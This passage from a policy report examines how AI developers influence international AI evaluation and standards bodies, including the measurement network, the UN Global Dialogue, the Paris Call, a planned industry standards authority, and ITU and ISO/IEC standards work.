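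The members ran a joint test before they met in San Francisco. They tested the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. Meta had released the model for anyone to download, so the members did not need the company's permission to obtain it, and an unreleased model would have been a harder test of cooperation.

In December 2025 CAISI hosted Network members and "representatives from industry and other technical ..." in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, also alongside a research conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions "industry leaders and civil society organisations" but does not name any of them.

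Microsoft and Google were partners in a different event in Seoul that month, the South Korean AI Safety Institute's two-day *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026). Their partnership does not show that either company attended the Network's meeting.

Developers attended the San Francisco meeting, and industry representatives of some kind attended those in San Diego and Seoul. The public accounts are not detailed enough to count company staff or follow them between meetings, as researchers did with Coca-Cola's employees at Codex. Publishing a list of guests and their employers would be a modest improvement, and the Network could do it without creating a membership tier.

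### The sources of the 2026 documents

The Network published a short list of conclusions in February 2026 and the longer guide in July. Both draw substantially on work by CAISI, which published its own draft between the San Diego meeting and the February list.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Network members and industry meet in San Diego |
| 30 January 2026 | NIST publishes CAISI's draft guidance on automated tests, AI 800-2 |
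| 13 February 2026 | NIST announces the Network's list of agreed practices and open questions |
| 31 March 2026 | Comments on NIST's draft close |
| July 2026 | The Network publishes its guide |

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, which it attributes to the network's members, and five open questions, which it attributes to discussions between members and the AI industry. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. The open questions include how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

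Read literally, this means companies helped raise questions while governments supplied the conclusions, but the division is less clear in the American account. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a preliminary consensus that emerged from exchanges in San Diego and reflected CAISI's own work, including AI 800-2. CAISI had developed that work "in close concert with industry and the scientific community".

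Developers could therefore have influenced the agreed practices through CAISI without proposing anything to the Network. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives a more specific reason to think so, because it says the draft is based partly on CAISI's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading American AI organisations. But it does not identify any passage that came from a company.

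The July guide builds "most notably" on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it throughout. It also repeats parts of the February list. The passage on the purpose of an evaluation is almost identical in both, except that "a reason" has become "a well-defined reason". The guide describes itself as the product of Network members' work and credits no company.

Many of the guide's other sources also come from the members. The guide recommends Inspect and Moonshot, testing software associated with the British and Singaporean institutes, and cites Singapore's starter kit for testing AI applications. None of the 27 works in its bibliography was issued by an AI developer in its own name, though several of the research papers have co-authors at Microsoft or Google DeepMind. Citing such papers is a normal way to use expertise, and readers can check the arguments in them.

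NIST invited anyone to comment on AI 800-2, which let developers suggest wording. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so researchers can compare the guide only with letters that commenters released themselves.

Two of the released letters came from outside industry. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew NIST's attention to its researchers' work on how reliably AI agents perform. The July guide cites a paper on that subject by Princeton researchers. The letter may have prompted the citation, but the guide's writers could easily have known of the paper without it. The paper had been public since February, and one of its authors, Sayash Kapoor, had written with staff of the British and American institutes.

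The other letter, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), came from 18 civil-society organisations. They wanted explicit civil-rights requirements and separate benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it. The guide contains neither. It mentions a hiring tool only to explain that a business may care more about missing good candidates than about letting through weak ones, or the reverse. The groups were writing to NIST, so the final version of NIST's AI 800-2 would be a fairer test of their influence.

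The nearest public equivalent from developers concerns a different text, NIST's outline for a broader standard on AI testing. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) draws on the expertise of member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The letter shows that developers take part in NIST's consultations, but not that they changed the Network's guide or AI 800-2, which NIST published four months after the letter.

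The comments may also have come too late to affect much of the guide, since many of its online sources were accessed on 27 March 2026, four days before NIST's deadline. But sources were still being added in May, so there was time to use the comments if CAISI passed them on.

Developers might welcome the guide's narrow scope, because some of the tests it leaves out could embarrass a company more than a benchmark score would. The guide covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much it helps a person carry out a task. But the guide says it starts with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and that the Network may cover the others later. The Network's next topic is AI agents.

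Government institutes also published answers to some of the questions that had come up in discussions with industry. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when money and time are short. Companies may have helped to choose these questions.

### Permission to test unreleased models

An institute usually needs a developer's permission to test a model before its release. By November 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to submit models to the American and British institutes, which published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked an institute's work could delay or limit access to its next model.

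Companies' expected preferences affected a proposal by Adan and colleagues for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes before any company had to object or make a threat. They warned that companies might be less willing to sign testing agreements if they knew that an institute would share the results more widely. They also advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because companies might want to control who saw their information.

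They had other good reasons for that advice. Detailed information about a powerful model could help someone copy its dangerous capabilities, and some members had weaker cybersecurity than others. Governments also might not want to share results with national-security implications.

Governments also have leverage over companies. Adan and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate with the American and British governments partly because they are located in those countries and more exposed to official pressure. The Network has no comparable leverage over them. In 2024, Adan and colleagues singled out the EU's AI Office as the member with significant regulatory power, which means it does not have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

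Developers continue to make agreements with individual members. In June 2026 OpenAI and South Korea's institute agreed to work on what New Kerala (2026) describes as a global framework for evaluating AI security. They also planned to exchange technical information for an assessment suited to the Korean language and society. OpenAI already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

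Such an agreement lets a developer help one government design a method, which that government can later recommend to the other nine. This would resemble the route through national delegations at Codex, except that the developer's role would not appear on a list of delegates. The Korean agreement came only weeks before the Network published its guide, so it probably had little effect on that text.

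The institutes still have a strong case for close contact with developers, because an evaluator without the developer's knowledge can get a test wrong. The same model can perform differently depending on which provider runs it and with what settings. An evaluator who does not know this may test a degraded version and wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous skill. CAISI also has a duty to work with companies, because the US commerce secretary told it in June 2025 to help industry develop voluntary standards.

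To catch degraded models, the guide advises evaluators to check that early results broadly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find a faulty setup, but depending on the developer's scores can be awkward because an evaluator that gets a lower score may doubt its own result first.

The guide does not cover evaluators' financial independence, although they may depend on companies for both access and income. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses this for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls on them to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Their organisations should not belong to a developer or do other significant business with one. Evaluators should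 also disclose the access they received, so that readers can tell when a company has withheld something.

Mandatory testing would remove more of the developers' leverage than any of these conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. They could be right about the motive, but a legal right to test models would still make an institute less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill.

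### Why "safety" left the name

Governments had begun to drop the word "safety" from their institutes' names before the Network dropped it from its own. During 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became CAISI. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members then discussed renaming the Network at a meeting in Canada, but some opposed it and the proposal failed.

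In October the same official, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by AI models towards security risks such as malicious use. Two months later the members adopted the new name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that attributed the change to a "re-focus" of priorities. The British government also referred to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither explanation identifies the members who had objected in the summer or the reason they changed their minds.

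American policy is the most likely cause. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". According to The National (2026), NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026. NIST said that the group's goals now included innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out President Trump's AI plan. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain moved away from safety in 2025 to align with the new American priorities.

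Some governments had their own interest in AI adoption before Trump returned to office. At the San Francisco meeting, a Singaporean official said that countries should worry about the "missed use" of AI as well as its misuse, but insisted that Singapore took safety seriously.

Lawfare lists industry pressure as one cause of democratic countries' wider shift of focus towards AI's benefits, but puts the Trump administration's influence first. Companies may have helped shape the administration's views, but no published account of the renaming identifies a company that asked for it. Not all developers wanted governments to do less about safety, as Amodei's proposals show.

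The institutes still work on dangerous capabilities under the new name. Canada's contribution in July 2026 discussed how much evaluators should disclose about tests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. But the Network now describes its purpose differently. In 2024 its members promised a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", while the 2026 guide emphasises measuring capabilities and helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

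## Companies in the UN AI dialogue and as signatories of the Paris Call

Developers attend the Network's meetings, but no public rules define their role. Two other processes gave companies a clearer role in 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Companies could register, submit papers and apply to help chair a session, but nobody negotiated a text. Four months later, ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside six governments.

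### A UN meeting with no text to negotiate

The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. All UN member states can take part, and so can companies, campaign groups, academics and technical experts if they register. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide written mainly for civil society, rates the Dialogue as "partly open" and warns that a place at one session does not guarantee a place at the next. New York will host the next session in May 2027.

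The organisers offered outsiders more than an observer's usual rights. A government representative and an outside representative would co-chair each of the four thematic sessions and help design the discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The United Nations asked governments to nominate ministers or other high-level figures, and outside organisations to nominate senior staff. Company executives could apply on the same terms as campaigners or professors.

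Whoever designs a session can decide which questions get time. This power matters much less in the Dialogue, which cannot produce anything binding, than in a body that writes standards, where giving it to companies would be a remarkable concession. The Dialogue's main output is a summary by its two overall chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments do not negotiate the summary, which Global Partners Digital points out reduces its political weight.

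A sympathetic government is less useful to a company in the UN AI dialogue than at Codex or in the climate talks, because no delegation can hold up the chairs' summary by objecting. A company would do better to persuade the chairs or the UN officials who support them. But the summary can report an opinion that most participants rejected, so a company's argument appearing there would be weak evidence that governments had accepted it.

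The summary could matter more in 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy they adopted in 2024 and from which the Dialogue grew. The Dialogue's results feed into that review, where a phrase that entered the summary unopposed could be cited as something the UN had already discussed.

### Where 1,500 submissions went

The organisers consulted for six months before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share, and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. At Codex, by contrast, only industry groups had commented at every stage of the formula review.

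*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), an announcement by the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first. Most other groups put safety first. The announcement gives no separate ranking for companies.

The agenda put AI's opportunities and wider implications first, unequal access second, safety third and human rights fourth. Safe AI comes first in the founding resolution's list of topics. Aneja and Gupta object to the agenda's order, which they think assumes that more access to AI is always desirable.

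Companies that sell AI profit from that assumption. But developing countries wanted access for their own reasons, and governments had just ranked capacity-building first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser also used the American speech to promote adoption and economic growth. The United States took part at working level, although Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent. Because so many governments already had these priorities, the order of the agenda is not evidence that companies influenced it.

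Aneja and Gupta praise the organisers for asking participants how the Dialogue itself should work, but complain that it remains "unclear how, and to what extent, these suggestions will be incorporated". Contributors therefore cannot tell whether the chairs used their proposals, and researchers cannot tell whether the chairs used those made by companies.

More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. It will continue with a session in New York, but the submissions probably did not bring this about, because the United Nations was already advertising that session while it was still inviting them. The Dialogue's mandate covers only that one further session, so an extension beyond it would be better evidence that submissions had influence. The chairs could settle many such questions by publishing, with each summary, a short list of the suggestions they adopted and who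 made them.

Aneja and Gupta also found that speakers seldom named those responsible for the harms they discussed, including the companies that build the most powerful models. This vagueness suits developers as well as governments that use AI for surveillance or war. Aneja and Gupta found little discussion of either use, although the UN secretary-general called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

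Executives had a more direct route to political leaders in Geneva that week. On 8 July the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to launch, held its first meeting. Tanner and colleagues list heads of state and government among its roughly 44 members, alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, who are full members. The commission's declared priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is unlikely to write a testing standard. But a chief executive seeking a president's attention would find it more useful than a two-minute statement in a plenary.

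### The scientific panel and its independence

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence to inform the Dialogue. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN itself. The panel published a preliminary report a week before the Geneva meeting.

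The AI panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. Codex also separates expert advice from political decisions, but its experts gave delegations specific residue limits to accept or reject. The AI panel's report describes trends and risks but contains no comparable figures, so governments and companies have much more room to argue about what follows from it.

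Members serving in a personal capacity do not represent their employers, but they may still have jobs, shares, consultancies or research grants in the AI industry. Many of the people who understand the newest models work or have worked for the companies that make them. The simplest way to check for such ties would be a detailed public declaration of interests from each member, which would have to cover research funding as well as salaries.

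The panel's independence is already in dispute. Tanner and colleagues' reading list includes a Tech Policy Press article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three others, whose title says that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". This criticism is about missing proof of independence and is not evidence that a company influenced the findings.

Bengio's other work shows how much serving in a personal capacity allows. In November he signed the Paris Call on behalf of LawZero, his AI safety organisation. LawZero is not a commercial developer, and Bengio's views on AI risk were already well known. Still, he had avoided policy recommendations as co-chair in July and was now endorsing a policy declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can take the signature into account because it is public, which they could not do with an undisclosed consultancy.

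### What the Paris Call commits companies to

In June, France invited several AI executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to a working lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in Évian. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government classes as a diplomatic statement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

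| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate, and how early evaluators get access |
| Test results | Signatories will publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
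| Incident alerts | Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely warnings | Deadlines, and whether to create a joint mechanism at all |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Which events should lead to a shutdown |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | When the channels will open |

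The testing promise has a second qualification, which limits it to support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets a government institute test some of its models could probably keep this promise without changing anything. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French blog post, adds that the declaration has no timetable or penalties.

The shutdown promise is more specific, and it covers models that a company uses internally but has not released. Its main limit is that it applies only to models under the company's control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, a technique known as abliteration. Developers signing the Paris Call "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, but do not promise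 any particular measure.

In a stronger sentence that has received less attention, the signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment could become the most demanding part of the declaration, but companies have nothing to comply with in countries that have no such standards.

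Critics have focused on the lack of common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Call too weak. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies had promised not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold, but each company set its own threshold. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* had already made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, under which developers assess themselves against acceptable risk levels they have chosen. The group points out that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs an outside certificate before it can be sold in Europe.

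Suppose two companies run the same test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and their models get the same score. One company delays its release because of the score, and the other goes ahead. Both would have kept their Paris promises. The public could at least see the difference, provided that neither company classed its result as sensitive. Defenders of the declaration could reasonably reply that governments cannot set a common limit until everyone measures the risk in the same way. That is a good argument for starting with tests, but it would be more convincing if there were a date for setting the limits.

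### Who signed and who stayed out

Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch list of the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. That same day, Technomedia counted twelve states on the French presidency's list, which did not include the United Kingdom or Japan. The declaration was open to new signatures, which could explain the added countries but not the contradictions between the lists.

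The wording also varies. The versions from Government.nl and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) say that the participants agreed on an urgent need for results in four areas, the last being "verification". The Canadian version lists only the first three. A participant may have asked for the change, or an official in Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft. A lobbyist would care about a word like "verification", but without the drafts nobody can tell whether the difference came from lobbying or a clerical error.

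Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had made commitments in Seoul. China and the United States did not sign either, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The lack of an American signature weakens the promise of strict compliance, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies and the government best placed to set their standards has not endorsed the declaration.

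### What changes when a company signs

Unlike an observer, which can help shape a rule without promising to follow it, a signatory makes a promise in its own name that others can hold it to. If OpenAI refused independent evaluators access to a dangerous model, critics could cite Altman's signature against him. They could do much less with a trade association's comments on a Codex draft.

Signing also gives a company bargaining power, because a declaration that advertises its corporate signatories needs their agreement, and each can ask for changes in return. Governments can adopt a text over an observer's objections, since the observer's name does not appear on it. The United States and its allies similarly threatened not to sign during the Council of Europe talks, where the internet companies were observers and had no signature to withhold.

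The declaration went ahead without Google and Meta, so a company could not veto it by refusing to sign. But a declaration on advanced AI would have had little credibility without OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, while losing a small start-up would have made little difference. The largest developers therefore had the best chance of softening the text. Companies that did not sign accepted none of its obligations, whereas a law would have applied to them regardless.

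The companies' participation may have weakened the Paris Call, as a comparison with a text issued only by governments suggests. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories called only for testing where appropriate and for exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

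The softer wording could reflect bargaining by companies, but the two groups of governments also differed, and leaders can demand strict rules more freely in an appeal than in a list of their own commitments. Anthropic, at least, had no obvious reason to resist mandatory tests in Paris, since Amodei had publicly called for them in June. The signatures show only that all the signatories found the qualifications acceptable.

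Joint signature also makes it unclear who is responsible for what. The promise of strict compliance begins with "We", which refers to both prime ministers and chief executives, even though companies comply with standards while governments enforce them. If a developer breaks a rule, the company and the government can each claim that the other failed first.

### The companies' own standards authority

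In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a provisional name) would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, writes Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would also certify outside auditors. As of 28 September, the working group was considering candidates for chief executive, and there was no public account of how the authority would enforce its standards.

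The model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. They went ahead alone after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a supervisor as purely their choice.

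The authority's standards would bind nobody outside it at first, but governments could adopt them later in several ways. One of the easiest is through the Paris Call, whose signatories promised to comply with standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A national regulator can recognise a standard that somebody else wrote, so one with few specialists could approve the companies' testing standard as it stands. OpenAI and Anthropic would then keep their Paris promise by following rules they had written themselves.

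The standard could fill a gap in American policy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing directly and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model falls under the arrangement. Officials who wanted to test models in that time would need a procedure, and the companies could have one ready. CAISI could then bring the same procedure to the Network, whose 2026 guide already relies heavily on CAISI's work.

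A company using this route would not need observer status anywhere, because it would have finished the important drafting before diplomats met. Governments would still make the formal decision, but they would be comparing a complete standard, already in use at three of the largest developers, with a text they had yet to write.

They might be right to accept it, because the companies know how their models behave, and a workable standard in 2027 could be safer than waiting until 2030 for an ideal one. Tom Wheeler took a middle position in a July 2026 article for Brookings, an American think tank. In the title, he urged the G7 to accept an "AI standards offer, but make it enforceable". Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

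A government could protect itself by publishing the proposed standard for comment before recognising it, and by keeping the right to change the tests and set its own risk limits. It should probably be most careful about how auditors are certified. The Paris Call requires evaluators to be independent, but if the planned authority certified them, a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would decide who was qualified to audit those companies.

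## Company members of the ITU and outside bodies in ISO's AI committee

A company with a finished testing method can also take it to an established standards body, whose texts governments already use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which now writes AI standards, is a UN agency that states run under a treaty, and companies join it as *Sector Members*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also write AI standards, through a joint committee called SC 42. Both are non-governmental, and their members are national standards bodies, but SC 42 admits other organisations as *liaisons*.

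Sector Members and liaisons cannot vote, but most can propose a new standard and lead the group that writes it. By contrast, an observer at Codex cannot even request an agenda item.

| | ITU Sector Member | SC 42 liaison, Category A | SC 42 liaison, Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to a single company | Yes | No | No |
| Propose a new standard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help write drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
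| Lead a drafting group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formal vote | No | No | No |

### How a company can write an ITU standard

ITU's *Recognition of the rights and obligations of all Sector Members* (2006), a resolution of its member states, opens nearly all of a sector's work to companies except formal votes and some treaty conferences. They can submit proposals, suggest agenda items, help draft texts and chair the study groups that develop standards. In July 2026 the chair of the cybersecurity study group was Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, an American chipmaker, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

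Lacking a vote limits companies' influence less than it might seem, because most ITU standards are never put to a vote. Fishman (2012), in *Rights of Member States, Sector Members, Associates and Academia Participants*, describes two routes to approval. On the traditional route, a study group adopts a text and governments must then approve it in a formal consultation. The fast track skips this consultation, and governments act alone only if a problem arises. At one meeting in April 2021, a study group sent 24 texts down the fast track and one down the traditional route.

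The ITU's rules bar any text with policy or regulatory implications from the fast track. But companies help decide which texts those are, since governments and Sector Members jointly choose the route when they adopt a topic for study. A company that wants to avoid a government vote therefore has good reason to present its proposal as purely technical.

### The facial-recognition proposal

In September 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned operator, proposed an ITU standard on requirements for face-recognition systems and supplied the first draft. ITU's *F.FRSReqs* (2017) lists no other sponsor. By November the work programme included a project on face recognition in video surveillance, apparently the same project under a narrower title.

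Two years later, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents. The equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the facial-recognition draft provided for storing features such as race, and a separate text on street lights closely matched a ZTE product. Hardly any human-rights specialists took part in the drafting.

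Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explained that a standard describing how a company's products already work gives that company a head start. Axios also expected China to present the standard as UN approval of how it used face recognition, which included surveilling Uighurs. But face recognition has ordinary uses, such as finding missing people, and cameras and databases from different makers need common file formats to work together.

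The study group moved the text from the fast track to the traditional route in March 2020, according to the official project record, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). For the June meeting, Britain submitted comments, and the United States and Canada jointly proposed a way forward (both papers are listed in ITU, 2020). The experts debated the options but did not reach consensus. In April 2021, 19 European governments and the EU proposed dropping the project (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2021), and the study group agreed to stop work that month.

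China Telecom had influence at the start, since it chose the topic and wrote the first text, but it did not get a standard. The change of route came only three months after the leak, so the press coverage probably contributed, though the public record gives no reason for the change. Governments may also have had mixed motives. The scholarly chapter *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* describes Western governments as rallying against a Chinese offensive, officially in the name of human rights. China Telecom's state ownership also makes it harder to separate the company's influence from the Chinese government's, a problem that Saudi Aramco raises in the climate talks.

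The ITU did advance other surveillance standards. The June 2020 meeting that deadlocked over faces completed standards for software-defined cameras and for video surveillance from mobile units, according to its summary (ITU 2020). The meeting that ended the project in April 2021 sent three more surveillance texts for fast-track approval and started work on four others (ITU's *SG16 results*, 2021). In December 2022 the ITU approved a standard for high-definition surveillance cameras. Its supporters included Huawei, Dahua, China Telecom and China Mobile (ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera*, 2022).

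The text most similar to the abandoned one covers vehicle recognition. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists three editors, including both from the facial-recognition project. It stayed on the fast track, and the ITU study group cleared it for final comments in October 2025. Recognising cars is less intrusive than recognising faces, but a camera that does so can still track a driver across a city. Governments can stop a company's text at the ITU, but they have to notice it first. So ITIF, an American think tank, urges them in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) to have "the right people paying attention".

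### AI benchmarks on the ITU's fast track

The ITU has since moved on to general-purpose AI. Its standard F.748.44 sets out how to benchmark *foundation models*, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. A study group agreed the text on 24 January 2025 and the ITU approved it on 16 March, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). Its table of contents lists requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but no heading concerns dangerous capabilities. A buyer can therefore probably learn more from the standard about a model's quality than about whether it could help with a cyberattack.

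A companion standard, F.748.77, followed in December 2025. It gives general criteria and procedures for assessing the performance, reliability and security of these models, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. It also went through the fast track, so the ITU treated both texts as having no policy or regulatory implications. That judgment is defensible for a list of test methods, but it could stop being true if a regulator required companies to use them.

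Supporters of F.748.44 are already using it to build a testing system that they describe as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads this work, and that an international initiative to develop the system further started in Geneva in July 2026. The ITU also launched two preparatory groups that week. One covers AI in robots and other physical machines. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments support the other, which covers verifying the identity of AI agents.

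It is hard to tell how far companies shaped the two model-testing standards. The ITU record for F.748.77 lists no supporting members, although the record for the surveillance camera standard names five organisations. Some of the companies with most at stake may not have taken part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that critics blame the ITU's loose procedures for poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have left. The ITU can still write AI standards without them, but more of the drafting falls to the companies that stay.

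### Who can join SC 42's work

Neither OpenAI nor Google could become a liaison of SC 42, because the rules in ISO/IEC (2026) require liaisons to be non-profit. A Category A liaison must also have members across the world or a broad region. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve each application. An industry association can qualify, as it can at Codex.

A Category A liaison can appoint experts to the working groups that write drafts, and those experts can lead the work. Its comments must get the same treatment as a national body's. Category C liaisons join a single working group, where they participate fully but cannot lead.

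A company can also send employees through a national standards body, which appoints experts in much the same way. These experts serve in a personal capacity, so a developer's engineer formally represents neither the employer nor the country, though the employer may still pay the engineer's salary and travel. Only the national bodies vote on the final text.

ISO lists 26 Category A liaisons for SC 42. They include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and a medical-technology lobby, a much broader mix than the observers in Codex's nutrition committee. Another is MLCommons, whose benchmarks have entered two ISO/IEC standards.

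### MLCommons and the 42119 standards

MLCommons grew out of a 2018 meeting of industry researchers and academics who wanted a common way to measure machine-learning performance. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) describes how their benchmark, MLPerf, led to a permanent consortium in December 2020. MLCommons has since added AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks. Its members fund it, and there are more than 125 of them, including technology providers, academics and researchers, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. Companies that sell AI systems and hardware therefore help pay for tests of such products, as do members that sell neither.

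After an SC 42 meeting in Sydney, MLCommons announced that its benchmarks were "now in ISO standards". Two parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI that refer to the benchmarks had reached the publication stage. Part 2 covers testing techniques throughout an AI system's life, and part 3 covers ways to check that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. MLCommons says both parts cite the benchmarks "as examples of standardized testing methodologies".

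The standards cite the MLCommons benchmark as an example, not a requirement, so a developer could follow either standard with a different benchmark. The citation also does not certify that a model with a good MLCommons score is safe. Such caution is practical because ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, and a model can outgrow a benchmark much sooner.

The citations clearly show that SC 42 drew on MLCommons' work, but how they came to be included is only partly known. MLCommons had the right to appoint experts and propose wording. It has not said who suggested the references, and SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login. A national expert looking for a well-known example could have chosen MLPerf without any prompting.

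MLCommons's current work could matter more. It is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers what makes a good benchmark and how to assess the quality and safety of generative AI. Because MLCommons makes benchmarks itself, it will help set the criteria buyers use to judge its own products and its rivals'. Few organisations have as much experience of the subject, so excluding it would make the standard worse. But the national bodies should check whether the criteria describe good benchmarks in general or only the way MLCommons builds them.

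MLCommons justifies its involvement by arguing, fairly, that if standards refer to openly developed benchmarks, a start-up or university laboratory can run the same tests as a large company without paying for a licence. The consortium also quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" and is frank that this is why it takes part.

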